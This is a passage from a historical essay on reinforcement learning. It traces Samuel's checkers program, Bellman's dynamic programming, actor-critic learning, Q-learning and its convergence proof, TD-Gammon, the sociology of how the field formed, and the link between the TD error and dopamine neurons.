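Samuel also used backed-up scores to improve the weights. At each turn, the program saved its formula's score for the current position. At its next turn, it subtracted that score from the backed-up score of the new position, and Samuel called the difference delta. Suppose the formula gave a position 4 points, and one turn later the look-ahead gives 7. Delta is 3, which suggests that the formula's score for the earlier position was too low. The program would then tend to give more weight to the features that had counted in that position's favor, and less to those that had counted against it. Samuel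 wanted the score of a position to "look like" the score of the position that play would probably lead to.

With no intermediate reward and no discounting, the temporal-difference (TD) error is also 7 − 4 = 3. Samuel used this difference less directly. His program tracked how often the sign of each feature's contribution agreed with the sign of delta, and set the weights from those correlations.

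Earlier and later scores can agree perfectly without making a good player, as they do when a formula gives every position a score of zero. Samuel guarded against this by computing the piece advantage separately and not letting the program change its weight. He noted that if he reversed the sign of this term, the program would learn to play a better and better game of "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose.

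An earlier version of the program learned by rote, and was in some ways even closer to Bellman's method. It stored positions from its games along with their backed-up scores. If it later met one of these positions at the end of a three-move look-ahead, it could use the stored score, which already reflected three further moves. The new backed-up score then reflected six moves, and the program stored that too. But when every path led to a win, the scores didn't favor the shortest one, and with two kings against one the program could wander indefinitely. Samuel fixed this by shrinking the score slightly each time the program backed it up by a move, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one. The discount γ has the same effect in the corridor, where A is worth less than B because it is farther from the reward.

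Samuel also ran into a problem familiar to control engineers. If the program changed its weights but kept using a score calculated with the old ones, the weights oscillated. He compared this to the way long delays in a feedback loop make an electrical circuit unstable.

After eight to ten hours of machine time, the program could play better than Samuel, but it did not reach expert level.

### A missed connection

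A game of checkers is a series of decisions in which the board position is the state, and Samuel's look-ahead backs up values from later states to earlier ones, as Bellman's equation does. The main difference is that Samuel's program took the lowest score at the opponent's turns, while Bellman averaged over chance. Barto writes that this connection surprised him most at the time, and that Samuel and Bellman were apparently unaware of each other's work. He had found no publication by either man that referred to the other.

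Bellman did cite Samuel at least once, however. A 1965 paper by Bellman, which Haworth (2020), in *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*, reproduces as supplementary material, begins by describing Samuel's checkers program as the most successful attempt to make computers play chess or checkers. It then gives an equation for perfect play, which in simpler notation is

f(p) = max min f(p′)

Here p is a position with White to move, and f(p) is 1 if White can force a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The position after White's move and Black's reply is p′. White chooses the move that maximizes f(p′), and Black chooses the reply that minimizes it. This is the rule behind Samuel's look-ahead, applied all the way to the end of the game.

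Bellman wanted to solve the equation exactly. He proposed dividing a game into stages separated by irreversible moves, such as captures, and solving the last stages first. He thought it safe to predict that computers would solve checkers completely within ten years, though it took until 2007. He did not discuss how Samuel's program learned.

Barto explains the missed connection by saying that early artificial intelligence had too little contact with control engineering and operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. He adds that checkers was far from the problems that interested Bellman, and that nobody thought of dynamic programming as relevant to learning. The 1965 paper counts against the point about checkers, at least for the 1960s, but it fits the point about learning well. In it, Bellman knew of a program famous for learning but considered only how to solve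 the game it played. He was also familiar with the mathematics of learning. In 1951 he and two colleagues wrote a long paper, which they never published, on an equation that came from the study of learning processes.

Dynamic programming was hard to connect to learning partly because it usually works backwards from the end of a process, while a learner's experience runs forwards. A learner can get the same effect by going through the process many times and passing its value estimates back one step at each move, but this is not obvious from Bellman's calculations. Researchers in artificial intelligence had also largely dismissed dynamic programming as a version of exhaustive search. They overlooked that it stores the result of each part of the search for later use, which makes it useful to a learner.

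Samuel himself moved away from learning by play. In a 1967 sequel, he trained his program mainly on about 250,000 positions from recorded games between masters, adjusting the weights to make its preferred moves match theirs. The program could study 300 to 600 moves a minute this way, compared with about one a minute in actual play. This was supervised learning, with the master's move as the correct answer, so Samuel no longer had to rely on what he now called "unreliable techniques" for judging moves.

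Paul Werbos connected reinforcement learning to control theory in 1977, in an article on forecasting global crises and on models of intelligence. According to Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, he was the first they knew of to propose algorithms like TD learning as a form of dynamic programming, which he called "heuristic dynamic programming". Werbos then developed his own line of reinforcement learning, in parallel with the one that Barto and Sutton were developing from Klopf's ideas about neurons.

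### An actor and a critic

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) took up a standard exercise in control. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the controller has to keep it upright by pushing the cart back and forth along a short track. An engineer who knows the equations of motion can design such a controller. The learning system received only a failure signal when the pole fell past a certain angle or the cart hit the end of the track, with no equations or teacher to guide it. Donald Michie, the inventor of the matchbox machine MENACE, had worked on the same task with R. A. Chambers in the 1960s.

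The system consists of two neuron-like units, which researchers now call the actor and the critic. The actor learns to choose the pushes, with some randomness. The critic learns to predict how much punishment lies ahead in each state, and its TD error gives the actor immediate feedback on the latest push.

Suppose failure counts as a reward of −1 and γ is 0.9. The critic has learned a value of −0.6 for a state in which the pole leans badly and −0.2 for one in which it is nearly upright. If a push takes the system from the leaning state to the nearly upright one, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.2) − (−0.6) = 0.42. The actor becomes more likely to push that way when the pole leans like that again, even though the reward was 0. If the pole falls instead, the error is −1 − (−0.6) = −0.4. The actor becomes less likely to repeat the push, and the critic lowers its estimate for the leaning state.

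Dynamic programming already had a procedure similar to actor-critic learning. In 1954, Bellman had suggested guessing a policy, calculating what it would earn, and using the results to improve it. Repeating these steps never makes the policy worse. The critic roughly corresponds to the calculation and the actor to the improvement. But Bellman's guarantee does not carry over, because the actor changes the policy before the critic has finished evaluating it, and the critic's values are only estimates.

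### Learning without the model

Watkins's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), placed reinforcement learning within Bellman's theory. The pole-balancing algorithm had seemed to Watkins "curiously unrelated to other theory", and he found the theory he was looking for in a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming. The textbook's methods required whoever did the calculations to know the whole Markov decision process. Watkins asked what would happen if a small animal or agent lived inside the process without knowing its structure. He called what such an agent could do "incremental dynamic programming".

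Barto, Sutton and Watkins showed how this works in their joint paper. If an agent follows a fixed policy, the correct values satisfy a simpler version of Bellman's equation, without the maximum. An estimate V is therefore wrong at state s by roughly

R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

The agent can't calculate this, because it doesn't know R or P. But it has just taken action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. It can use r in place of the average reward, and V(s′) in place of the average over next states. The result is r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the TD error.

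A single sample of this kind may be far off. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 in 70 percent of cases and a state worth 0 in the rest. The true average is 0.7, but the agent sees either 1 or 0. If it moves its estimate only a small part of the way toward each sample, the samples average out over many visits, and the estimate settles near 0.7 before discounting. The agent samples outcomes from the world instead of computing them from a model, and each step requires only a little arithmetic.

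Samples can also come from a simulation. In the 1990s, Barto's student Robert Crites trained a program to dispatch four elevators in a ten-story building, a system with more than 10²² states by his estimate. Barto tried to write down the probabilities of moving from one state to another but found this too difficult, because they resulted from passengers arriving, people pressing buttons and cars moving, all at once. Crites's simulator could still generate one state after another. After 60,000 hours of simulated operation, which took four days on a workstation, his program did better in simulation than the best conventional dispatching rules that he and Barto knew of.

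### Q-learning

To choose the action that leads to the best state, an agent needs a model of where each action leads as well as the values of the states. Watkins's solution was for the agent to learn a value for each combination of state and action. This value, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Once it has learned these values, it only has to choose the action with the largest Q in its current state.

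After each step, the agent changes one number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old Q(s, a). As in the TD rule, α is the learning rate. The term maxᵦ Q(s′, b) is the largest Q for any action b in the next state, so it is the agent's current estimate of that state's value under the best policy. The agent can try a different action next to see what happens and still learn about the best policy, because the update uses the largest Q in s′ whatever the agent actually does there.

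Now suppose an agent starts in the corridor without knowing the layout. All its Q-values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and it happens to walk straight to the goal each time. On the first pass, stepping right from A gives no reward and leads to a square where every Q-value is still 0, so Q(A, right) stays at 0. Stepping right from B gives a reward of 1, so Q(B, right) rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On the second pass, stepping right from A leads to a square whose estimated value is now 0.5, so Q(A, right) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. Q(B, right) becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

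| | Q(A, right) | Q(B, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 pass | 0 | 0.5 |
| After 2 passes | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After 3 passes | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After 5 passes | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| After 10 passes | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Calculated from the known model | 0.9 | 1 |

The agent gets close to Bellman's values but needs ten trips, because the reward's effect on the values spreads back from the goal by only one square per pass. In a corridor of 100 squares, the first square would still have a value of 0 after 99 passes. The agent also hasn't learned anything about stepping left. The correct Q for stepping left is 0.81 on both squares (assuming that an agent that steps left from A hits a wall and stays where it is), but the agent can only learn this by trying it.

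### What the 1992 proof established

Watkins's thesis sketched a proof that Q-learning finds the right values. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, pointed out that the sketch did not show convergence with probability 1, and the two published a full proof in *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992). The proof covers an agent in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a γ below 1. The agent keeps its Q-values in a table, with a separate entry for each state and action. Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry converges to its correct value with probability 1 if two further conditions hold.

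The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan note that no method could guarantee finding the best policy without this, since an action that seems bad may just have had a run of bad luck. The learning rates must also shrink, but not too fast. For each state and action, the rates used on successive tries must add up to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... meets both requirements. If the rates shrank too fast, the agent might never correct a bad initial guess, and if they didn't shrink, chance rewards would keep changing its estimates. A constant rate of 0.5 works in the corridor because nothing there happens by chance.

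The proof uses an imaginary card game. The agent records each step of its experience on a card, with the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the learning rate, and puts the card on top of a deck. The bottom card holds the agent's initial guesses. To take an action, the player discards cards from the top until one matches the current state and action, then flips a coin whose probability of heads is the learning rate on that card. If the coin lands heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state listed on it, and continues with the cards below. If it lands tails, the player discards the card and keeps looking. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial guess for that state and action, and the game ends.

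Watkins and Dayan showed that the agent's current Q-values are exactly the correct values for this game. They also showed that as the deck grows, the game's rewards and probabilities approach those of the real process, so the Q-values must approach the correct values for the real process.

The theorem gave reinforcement learning a guarantee of reaching the best policy without a model, which most of its methods had lacked. It sets no limit on how long this will take and doesn't specify how the agent should explore. Watkins has since written that reinforcement learning "only provides half an algorithm", the other half being the control of exploration. The theorem also requires the agent to store its values in a table, which is impossible for most problems of interest. Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly if the agent represents the values in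 another way.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, showed in the early 1990s what reinforcement learning could do with a problem far too large for a table. Unlike an unknown corridor, backgammon has known rules and dice odds, so dynamic programming could in principle find the best way to play. But the game has about 10²⁰ positions. Barto and his colleagues estimated that a single sweep through them would have taken the fastest computers of the day more than 1,000 years, and standard dynamic programming requires many sweeps.

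TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. A neural network estimated the value of each position, and the TD rule adjusted the network, much as Samuel had adjusted his scoring formula. Because positions with similar features produce similar outputs, learning from one position also changed the network's estimates for others that had never come up in its games.

The program played more than a million games. Even at 100 moves a game, a million games cover at most 100 million positions, or one in every trillion possible positions. These were mostly the right ones to study, because many of the possible positions hardly ever come up in real play, and a player loses little by not knowing what to do in them. Standard dynamic programming spends as much effort on these rare positions as on common ones.

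Barto had thought of reinforcement learning as slow, and it was slow compared with supervised learning. TD-Gammon led him to compare it with dynamic programming instead, and by that standard a million games was very little. The program only approximated the best strategy, and the 1992 theorem did not apply to its network, but it played nearly as well as the world's strongest players.

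## Was it analogy that made reinforcement learning, and what conditions did it need?

By the time of TD-Gammon, reinforcement learning combined ideas about animals with equations from control theory. One can read its history in at least three ways. Perhaps the field grew out of an analogy, with animals as the source and machines as the target. Perhaps researchers noticed that two fields already shared a formal template, the same mathematics, and so needed no analogy. Or perhaps several fields found the same idea separately and merged afterwards.

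Which of these readings fits an episode depends on what people knew at the time, and no single reading fits every episode. An analogy should have given its user something the target field lacked. For a shared template, both fields must have had the equations before anyone compared them. For a rediscovery, the later discoverer must not have known about the earlier work.

### What Sutton took from animals

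Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the clearest case of analogy. In March 2026, Sutton told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that it was "the best thing I ever did" and that it came from thinking about animals. His example was an animal that presses a bar to get food. The dispenser makes a noise just before the food arrives, and the animal soon finds the noise itself rewarding. When it hears the noise, it goes from not expecting food to expecting it. Sutton argued that the animal should have expected the food sooner, so the rise in its expectation measures an error in its earlier prediction.

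Psychologists contributed the idea that a predictor of reward acts as a reward. This suggested, by analogy, that a machine might learn from its own predictions in the same way. Most machine learning researchers in the 1970s had no use for this idea because they were working on supervised learning.

The mapping changed most of what it carried across:

| Animal learning | Reinforcement learning | What changed |
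|---|---|---|
| Animal | Agent | The agent needs no body or instincts, and may be a program that plays a game |
| Stimulus | State | A stimulus is something the animal senses, but a state must include everything about the past that affects the future |
| Reinforcer, such as food | Reward signal | The designer chooses a number, and no bodily need has to lie behind it |
| Secondary reinforcer, such as the noise of the dispenser | Value | A vague power to reward became a defined quantity, the total future reward expected |
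| Drive, such as hunger | None | The basic scheme leaves it out |
| Homeostasis | None | The agent maximizes reward instead of keeping anything steady |

The last two omissions were large. In Hull's theory of learning, a need such as hunger produces a drive, and food reinforces behavior because it reduces the drive. This explains why food is rewarding and why it stops being rewarding after a big meal. Reinforcement learning has no such explanation because it takes the reward signal as given. That lets the same algorithm learn backgammon or elevator dispatching, which involve no biological need.

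Holyoak's emphasis on purpose explains this choice better than Gentner's systematicity principle does. By Gentner's principle, Klopf would be expected to keep the chain from need to drive to food to relief, because it is a connected system. But his aim was a theory of maximizing, and homeostasis had no place in it. Barto still agrees with Klopf. He told Communications of the ACM that Minsky had once made a similar remark, that homeostatic systems are very good at doing nothing.

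Sutton might not accept the word "analogy" here. When Mitchell praised his work for linking computing with psychology, he replied that to him the two "are one". He thinks of a science of mind that covers both animals and machines and is neither engineering nor natural science. If he is right, a rat and a program are two examples of the same thing, much as the solar system and the atom are two examples of a central force system. But an investigator can reach a general theory through an analogy, as Thomson did with heat and electricity, and Sutton knew a lot about how animals learn before there was a general theory that covered both animals and machines.

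Samuel's checkers program is a more serious objection to the claim that analogy made reinforcement learning, because it had already used later predictions to correct earlier ones without drawing on animal learning. The analogy was therefore only one possible route to the TD rule. It did more to define the problem than to supply the rule. A researcher who starts with animals assumes that the learner wants things and that nobody tells it the right action, assumptions that machine learning had lost.

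### Equations that two fields already had

The match that Sutton and Barto noticed in 1981 between the Rescorla-Wagner and Widrow-Hoff rules fits the template reading. A result about either rule now applied to both, and they didn't have to carry anything from one side to the other.

Watkins's work on dynamic programming is harder to classify. The Markov decision process was already worked out mathematically, and he recognized that the pole-balancing program of Barto, Sutton and Anderson was solving a problem of that form. That step relied on a shared template. But Bellman's methods required a complete model, and Watkins avoided this requirement by picturing a small animal inside the process, meeting one state at a time. That restriction, which he took from an animal's situation, led him to Q-learning.

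Once the template was in place, researchers could present the field without its history. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) described reinforcement learning to control engineers at the American Control Conference in Boston as a simple, direct approach to adaptive optimal control. Adaptive control deals with systems whose behavior isn't fully known in advance. Their example was Q-learning, and they stressed what Watkins had proved about decision problems with unknown probabilities, a claim an engineer could judge without any view on animal learning.

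### Separate discoveries

Sutton and Barto's textbook leans toward the third reading. Its history section, which a blog reposted as *History of Reinforcement learning (IRL part-2)* (2020), describes two threads, one from the psychology of animal learning and one from optimal control, which mostly involved no learning. A "less distinct" thread about temporal-difference methods linked them to some extent, and all three came together in the late 1980s.

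Before the separate lines of work in reinforcement learning merged, researchers developed related methods without building on each other's work. Samuel and Bellman did so in the 1950s. Werbos connected dynamic programming with learning in 1977, and Watkins made the connection again a decade later from a different starting point. Barto recalls that when he and Sutton developed TD learning, they didn't at first fully appreciate how close it was to Samuel's method. He spent his early career worrying that he was only "reinventing the wheel".

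Rediscovery can't explain the merger, though. The threads had stayed apart for about thirty years, and joining them took somebody who knew enough about two of them to see the connection and could then interest other people in it. On the evidence so far, the problem and the TD rule came from analogy, the theory came from a shared template, and rediscovery describes the decades before either of these happened. How the people who joined the threads came to be in a position to do so is a matter of biography.

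### Five years at Amherst

In high school, Sutton was intrigued by the idea that machines might have minds. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton*, few universities offered computer science degrees when he started college, so he enrolled in psychology at Stanford and took computing courses on the side. *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner*, a profile from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, describes his frustration with psychology's "calcified thinking" and resistance to new ideas.

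Sutton also searched the Stanford library for work on learning machines and found mostly pattern recognition. "And I knew from psychology that animals do very different things," he recalled in *A Rewarding Line of Work*, a news story in Communications of the ACM. The only author he found who wrote about rewards was Klopf, who worked for the US Air Force. Sutton wrote to him, they met for lunch, and Klopf suggested that he apply to the University of Massachusetts at Amherst.

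Klopf had persuaded the Air Force to fund a project to find out whether his idea of pleasure-seeking neurons had any merit. The project was based at a center for research spanning neuroscience and artificial intelligence. Michael Arbib, William Kilmer and Nico Spinelli had founded the center. Barto, who had a degree in mathematics and a doctorate in computer science, was already there as a postdoctoral researcher. Sutton joined him about a year later, after graduating in 1978.

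Barto and Sutton then had five years with few obligations. Barto didn't have to teach, Sutton was taking classes, and the professors in charge left them alone. The Air Force and later the National Science Foundation funded the work, and the two men had to deliver little more than a report. They spent the time reading the early history of machine learning and the psychology of conditioning, and so discovered that trial-and-error learning had disappeared from machine learning research. "We had the luxury of being able to be unfashionable," Barto said. Most of their colleagues in artificial intelligence were then building expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists.

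The funders had paid for an assessment of Klopf's ideas about neurons and got something else. A stricter contract might have kept Barto and Sutton on neurons, or required a working pattern recognizer by the end of the second year. This is a guess, but Sutton seems to agree that researchers benefit from such freedom. On March 5, 2025, the computing society ACM named him and Barto the winners of the 2024 Turing Award for "developing the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning" (ACM, 2025). Sutton said he would probably donate his half of the $1 million prize to an institute he had co-founded to give young scientists the same kind of freedom. Barto hoped to spend his half on fellowships for graduate students.

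### An interruption at Irvine

Before he came to reinforcement learning, Watkins was a graduate student at King's College, Cambridge, from 1982 to 1985, where he tried to formalize Jean Piaget's theories of how intelligence develops in children. By his own account he got nowhere, and he left for the research laboratories of the electronics company Philips in Surrey, where he worked on expert systems and decision trees.

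In 1987 Philips sent Watkins to a machine learning workshop in Irvine, California, although he had no paper to present. Bored during one talk, he interrupted to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning. "Oh that's all been done," the speaker replied, and carried on. Watkins realized he had not seen any machine learning research that dealt with animals. During the coffee break, Sutton told him he had liked the question and gave him copies of some papers, including the one on pole balancing.

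Watkins read that paper over and over on the flight home. He felt sure that some existing theory explained why the algorithm worked, and looked for it in the company library. There he found *Applied Dynamic Programming*, the textbook that Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus had published 25 years earlier. He counts it as luck that the library was "small and a little out of date". In a large, up-to-date one, he might have searched for much longer, or started with newer books on control that were less relevant to his question.

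In the spring of 1989, Barto happened to be on sabbatical at King's, Watkins's old college. Watkins showed him an early draft of his thesis, Barto and Sutton both commented on it, and Barto agreed to be an external examiner. Barto was soon going back to the United States, which gave Watkins a deadline, and Watkins submitted the thesis in May. The three wrote two papers together that year on how the actor-critic method relates to dynamic programming. For some time afterwards, if Watkins remembers rightly, Barto and Sutton mailed photocopies of the unpublished thesis to American researchers who asked for it.

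Werbos had arrived at dynamic programming by a different route ten years earlier, which suggests that someone would probably have connected it to reinforcement learning even without the rude question and the old book. But his version had not reached the researchers around Barto and Sutton by the time they needed it, so the chance meetings probably did affect when the connection came into general use and who got credit for it.

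### How far to trust the memoirs

Nearly all of this comes from participants recalling events thirty to fifty years later. Barto's account dates from 2019, and Watkins and Sutton told their stories after the Turing Award had increased interest in them. Studies of working laboratories suggest that scientists often forget the analogies that helped them, and people can also come to remember their work as more orderly than it was.

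The memoirs contain some small errors. Watkins dates the award to 2025, the year it was announced, and Barto had found no publication in which Bellman mentioned Samuel, though there is at least one. Even careful participants can be wrong about facts that others can check, and nobody can check some of what they recall, such as what Sutton said over coffee in Irvine.

The order of the ideas is better documented, because publications from the time record it. Klopf's 1972 report describes the pleasure-seeking neuron. The 1981 comparison with the Rescorla-Wagner rule shows that Barto and Sutton were reading the literature on conditioning while they developed their algorithms, and Watkins's thesis sets out the link to dynamic programming. The claim that TD learning came from research on animal learning therefore doesn't rest on Sutton's memory alone. Motives are harder to establish. Barto and Sutton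 both say that freedom was essential, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be, because they have worked together and told this history for more than forty years.

The Amherst story is also subject to selection bias, because journalists interview Turing Award winners about their undemanding grants, but not the many people whose undemanding grants led to nothing. Five free years were enough for Barto and Sutton to succeed with this question, but we can't tell from their story how often such freedom produces results, or whether they would have failed without it.

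### People with two roles

One way around the lack of a comparison is to look at cases where the same ideas did not produce a new field. The sociologists Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins (1966) did this for experimental psychology in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*. They argued that the ideas needed for a new discipline are usually available for a long time, in several places, before the discipline starts to grow, and that growth begins when people see an idea as a chance for a new occupation and professional identity, as well as finding it interesting.

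Psychology grew first in Germany, although French and British scholars had promising ideas too. Ben-David and Collins attribute this to the job market for professors. German universities created fifteen chairs of physiology between 1850 and 1864 and filled them with fairly young men, who kept them for decades. From 1873 to 1910 physiology gained only two more chairs, while philosophy gained eight. An ambitious physiologist had better prospects in philosophy, but physiologists looked down on it. Wilhelm Wundt spent 17 years as a lecturer, failed to get the chair of physiology at Heidelberg, and moved to philosophy in 1874. On their account, he kept his self-respect by bringing the experimental methods of physiology with him, and so created the role of the experimental psychologist.

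Ben-David and Collins call this a role hybrid. In an idea hybrid, by contrast, someone combines ideas from two fields but keeps an existing job and identity. The two sociologists count someone as a founder only if he trained students who went on to work in the new field. Gustav Fechner measured sensation experimentally in the 1850s but left no school of followers, so he does not meet this test. Historians, beginning with Dorothy Ross in 1967, have criticized Ben-David and Collins's treatment of Wundt, but the distinction between role and idea hybrids is still useful for reinforcement learning.

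The idea that a new field needs people who make a career of it fits the false starts well. Farley, Clark, Samuel and Widrow all worked on trial-and-error learning for a time, but none of them made it his occupation. Barto and Sutton did, and they count as founders. Barto trained Sutton and Anderson, among others, and former students have run his laboratory since he retired in 2012. Watkins is a good example of an idea hybrid, someone who combines ideas from different fields without making a career of the result. He left Philips at the end of 1989 to work for hedge funds in London, and apart from the 1992 proof with Dayan he did no active research on the subject for several years. Q-learning survived his departure because other people had made a career of this kind of research.

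The part of the theory about competition and prestige fits less well. Sutton did move from psychology to computer science, but as a new graduate he had no position to lose, and there is no sign that a shortage of jobs drove him out. Psychology had been his second choice from the start. He brought psychologists' concepts with him, not the methods of a more prestigious field, and the mathematics that later made reinforcement learning respectable to engineers came from control theory.

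Sutton also came late to a secure academic role. After his doctorate in 1984, he spent nine years at a laboratory of the telephone company GTE, and then a period at Amherst as what he calls an "unpaid, part-time 'Senior Research Scientist'", when he and Barto wrote their textbook. Wundt used his chair at Leipzig to build a discipline, but much of reinforcement learning was already built when Sutton became a professor in 2003. The field had its convergence theorem, its backgammon program and its standard text. Industrial laboratories and Barto's post at Amherst had kept the work going until then. Sutton told Mitchell that he used to warn people about this kind of life, because those who work between disciplines can "end up with no discipline".

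A group with a shared identity isn't enough either. Following the Soviet mathematician and physicist Mikhail Tsetlin, mathematicians had studied learning automata since the early 1960s. These devices choose among actions at random and adjust the probabilities according to reward. Research on them had produced a substantial literature and a survey, but Barto notes that reinforcement learning stayed on the margin of artificial intelligence. Basic learning automata look for the best action in a single unchanging situation, so they were of little use to a program that must decide what to do at each point in a game.

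### Trading between fields

The historian of science Peter Galison, in *Trading Zone*, examined how groups cooperate without sharing a language or even a view of what exists. His example was physics, where theorists, experimenters and instrument makers have their own journals and meetings. Anthropologists had described peoples who trade successfully although each side gives the goods a different meaning. These peoples often develop a contact language, which may begin as a jargon of a few terms, grow into a simplified pidgin, and finally become a creole, which is a full language. Galison proposed that scientific groups do the same, and called the place where they do it a trading zone.

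A trade requires only partial agreement. In *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), Galison gives the example of swapping a salt shaker for a statuette. One party may see the statuette as a sacred object and the other as an ornament, as long as they agree on the exchange. His scientific example is a procedure for setting two distant clocks by sending a signal back and forth and allowing for its travel time. Henri Poincaré used it as a mapmaker measuring longitude, as a physicist and as a philosopher. Galison sees no point in asking which field the procedure belongs to, just as Times Square doesn't belong to any one of the streets that cross there.

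The TD error is a similar meeting point between fields. To a psychologist, r + γV(s′) − V(s) measures surprise. To a control engineer, it is a noisy sample of how far a set of values is from satisfying Bellman's equation. The programmer of a pole balancer needs it to decide whether the last push was good. All three can work on the same formula without agreeing on whether anything is being rewarded in the ordinary sense. The field's vocabulary is mixed, as Galison would expect, with "reinforcement" from psychology and "policy" from Bellman. Control engineers usually write about controllers that minimize cost, while reinforcement learning researchers write about agents that maximize reward, but changing the sign turns one problem into the other.

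However, the trading zone doesn't fully explain how the field began. Galison modeled the idea on wartime radar work, where physicists and radio engineers had to talk to each other to build a device. But no control theorist took part in the conversations at Irvine or King's, and Watkins got Bellman's ideas from a book. The center at Amherst did bring neuroscience and computing together, though Barto and Sutton remember being left alone there more than they remember exchanging ideas.

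The exchange between fields came afterwards. Sutton, Barto and Williams took their methods to control engineers in 1991, and most theorists of reinforcement learning came to use Markov decision processes as their common language. In 2013, Barto opened the first multidisciplinary conference on reinforcement learning and decision making, at Princeton. He told a mostly young audience not to let the fear of reinventing existing ideas hold them back, but asked them to call any idea they did reinvent by its existing name.

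## What did reinforcement learning give back to the study of the brain?

In the 1990s, researchers found that an algorithm that grew out of research on animal learning also described the activity of a small group of cells in monkeys' brains. These cells release dopamine, a chemical messenger, and lie mainly in two neighboring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibers reach large areas of the brain.

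Neuroscientists had already connected dopamine with reward. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) lists some of the reasons. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effect on other cells. Rats press a bar to stimulate their dopamine pathways electrically, and often prefer this to food or sex. Animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors are slower to learn to press a bar for food. But losing dopamine cells also causes severe problems with movement, so it wasn't clear what the cells were signaling.

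### What Schultz recorded

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one experiment, a monkey reached into a covered box that sometimes held a piece of apple on the end of a wire. *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) reports that the neurons fired a burst when the monkey touched the food, but not when it moved its arm, searched an empty box or touched a bare wire. More than 80 percent of the recorded neurons behaved this way. When the box's door opened to signal food, 77 percent of the neurons fired at the opening and did not respond to the food.

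Another experiment followed this change as it happened. When a light came on, the monkey had to move its hand to a lever, and half a second after pressing it, the monkey received a drop of juice. Early in training, the burst came after the juice. Once the monkey had learned the task, the burst came after the light, and the juice had little effect.

In a related task with two levers, a monkey that pressed the wrong one got no juice. The neuron's firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice would have come. Nothing in the monkey's surroundings marked that moment, so the neuron's firing must have depended on information about when the juice was due.

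Another result shows that the neurons don't fire at every signal of reward. One light showed the monkey which lever to press, and a second signaled when to press it. The neurons responded to the second light when its delay after the first varied unpredictably between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, but not when the delay was always exactly one second.

### The same patterns from the TD rule

The temporal-difference (TD) error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), changes in the same way during learning. Suppose a light comes on, one moment of waiting follows, and then juice worth 1 arrives. Let γ be 1 and the learning rate 0.5. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the value of the state before it stays at 0. The rule then gives these errors:

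| Trial | When the light comes on | When the wait begins | When juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| After learning, with juice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After learning, without juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial nothing predicts the juice, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After learning, the light takes the animal from a state worth 0 to one worth 1, which gives an error of 1. The juice then produces no error, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A neuron can't fire a negative number of times, so the model assumes a steady background rate that errors raise or lower.

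The Rescorla-Wagner rule, which treats a trial as one event, gives the same errors as the TD rule for expected and missing rewards, but no separate error when the light comes on. The burst at the light is therefore the part of the match that favors the TD rule over the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

To get the timing right, Schultz and colleagues gave every moment after the light its own adjustable weight, in effect treating each moment as a separate state. They acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over time. How well the model fits their own data depends on that representation. When juice came half a second early or late, the neurons fired when it arrived, as the model implies, but they paused at the usual time only when the juice was late. Under the rule as written, they should also pause at the usual time after early juice, because the weights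 that predict juice at that time are still active. To avoid this, a modeler has to assume that the early juice ends the wait.

### How the match was made

Peter Dayan had worked with Watkins on the 1992 proof about Q-learning. According to Walker, in *Memory and the Brain*, Dayan recognized the pattern in Schultz's data while at the Salk Institute. He, Read Montague and Terrence Sejnowski developed a model of how the brain might compute such an error. Montague recalls that journals rejected the work seven times before it appeared in 1996. The following year, he and Dayan published the better-known *Science* article with Schultz. "Somehow we tripped and guessed a basically correct setting," Montague said in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013).

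Their model gave each term of the equation a place in the brain:

| TD learning | Proposed counterpart in the brain |
|---|---|
| Reward, r | Input to the dopamine neurons about food or juice |
| Change in value, γV(s′) − V(s) | Input that began in the cortex and reflects changes in what the animal senses |
| TD error | Dopamine firing above or below the background rate |
| Correction of the values | Changes in the strength of connections where dopamine arrives |

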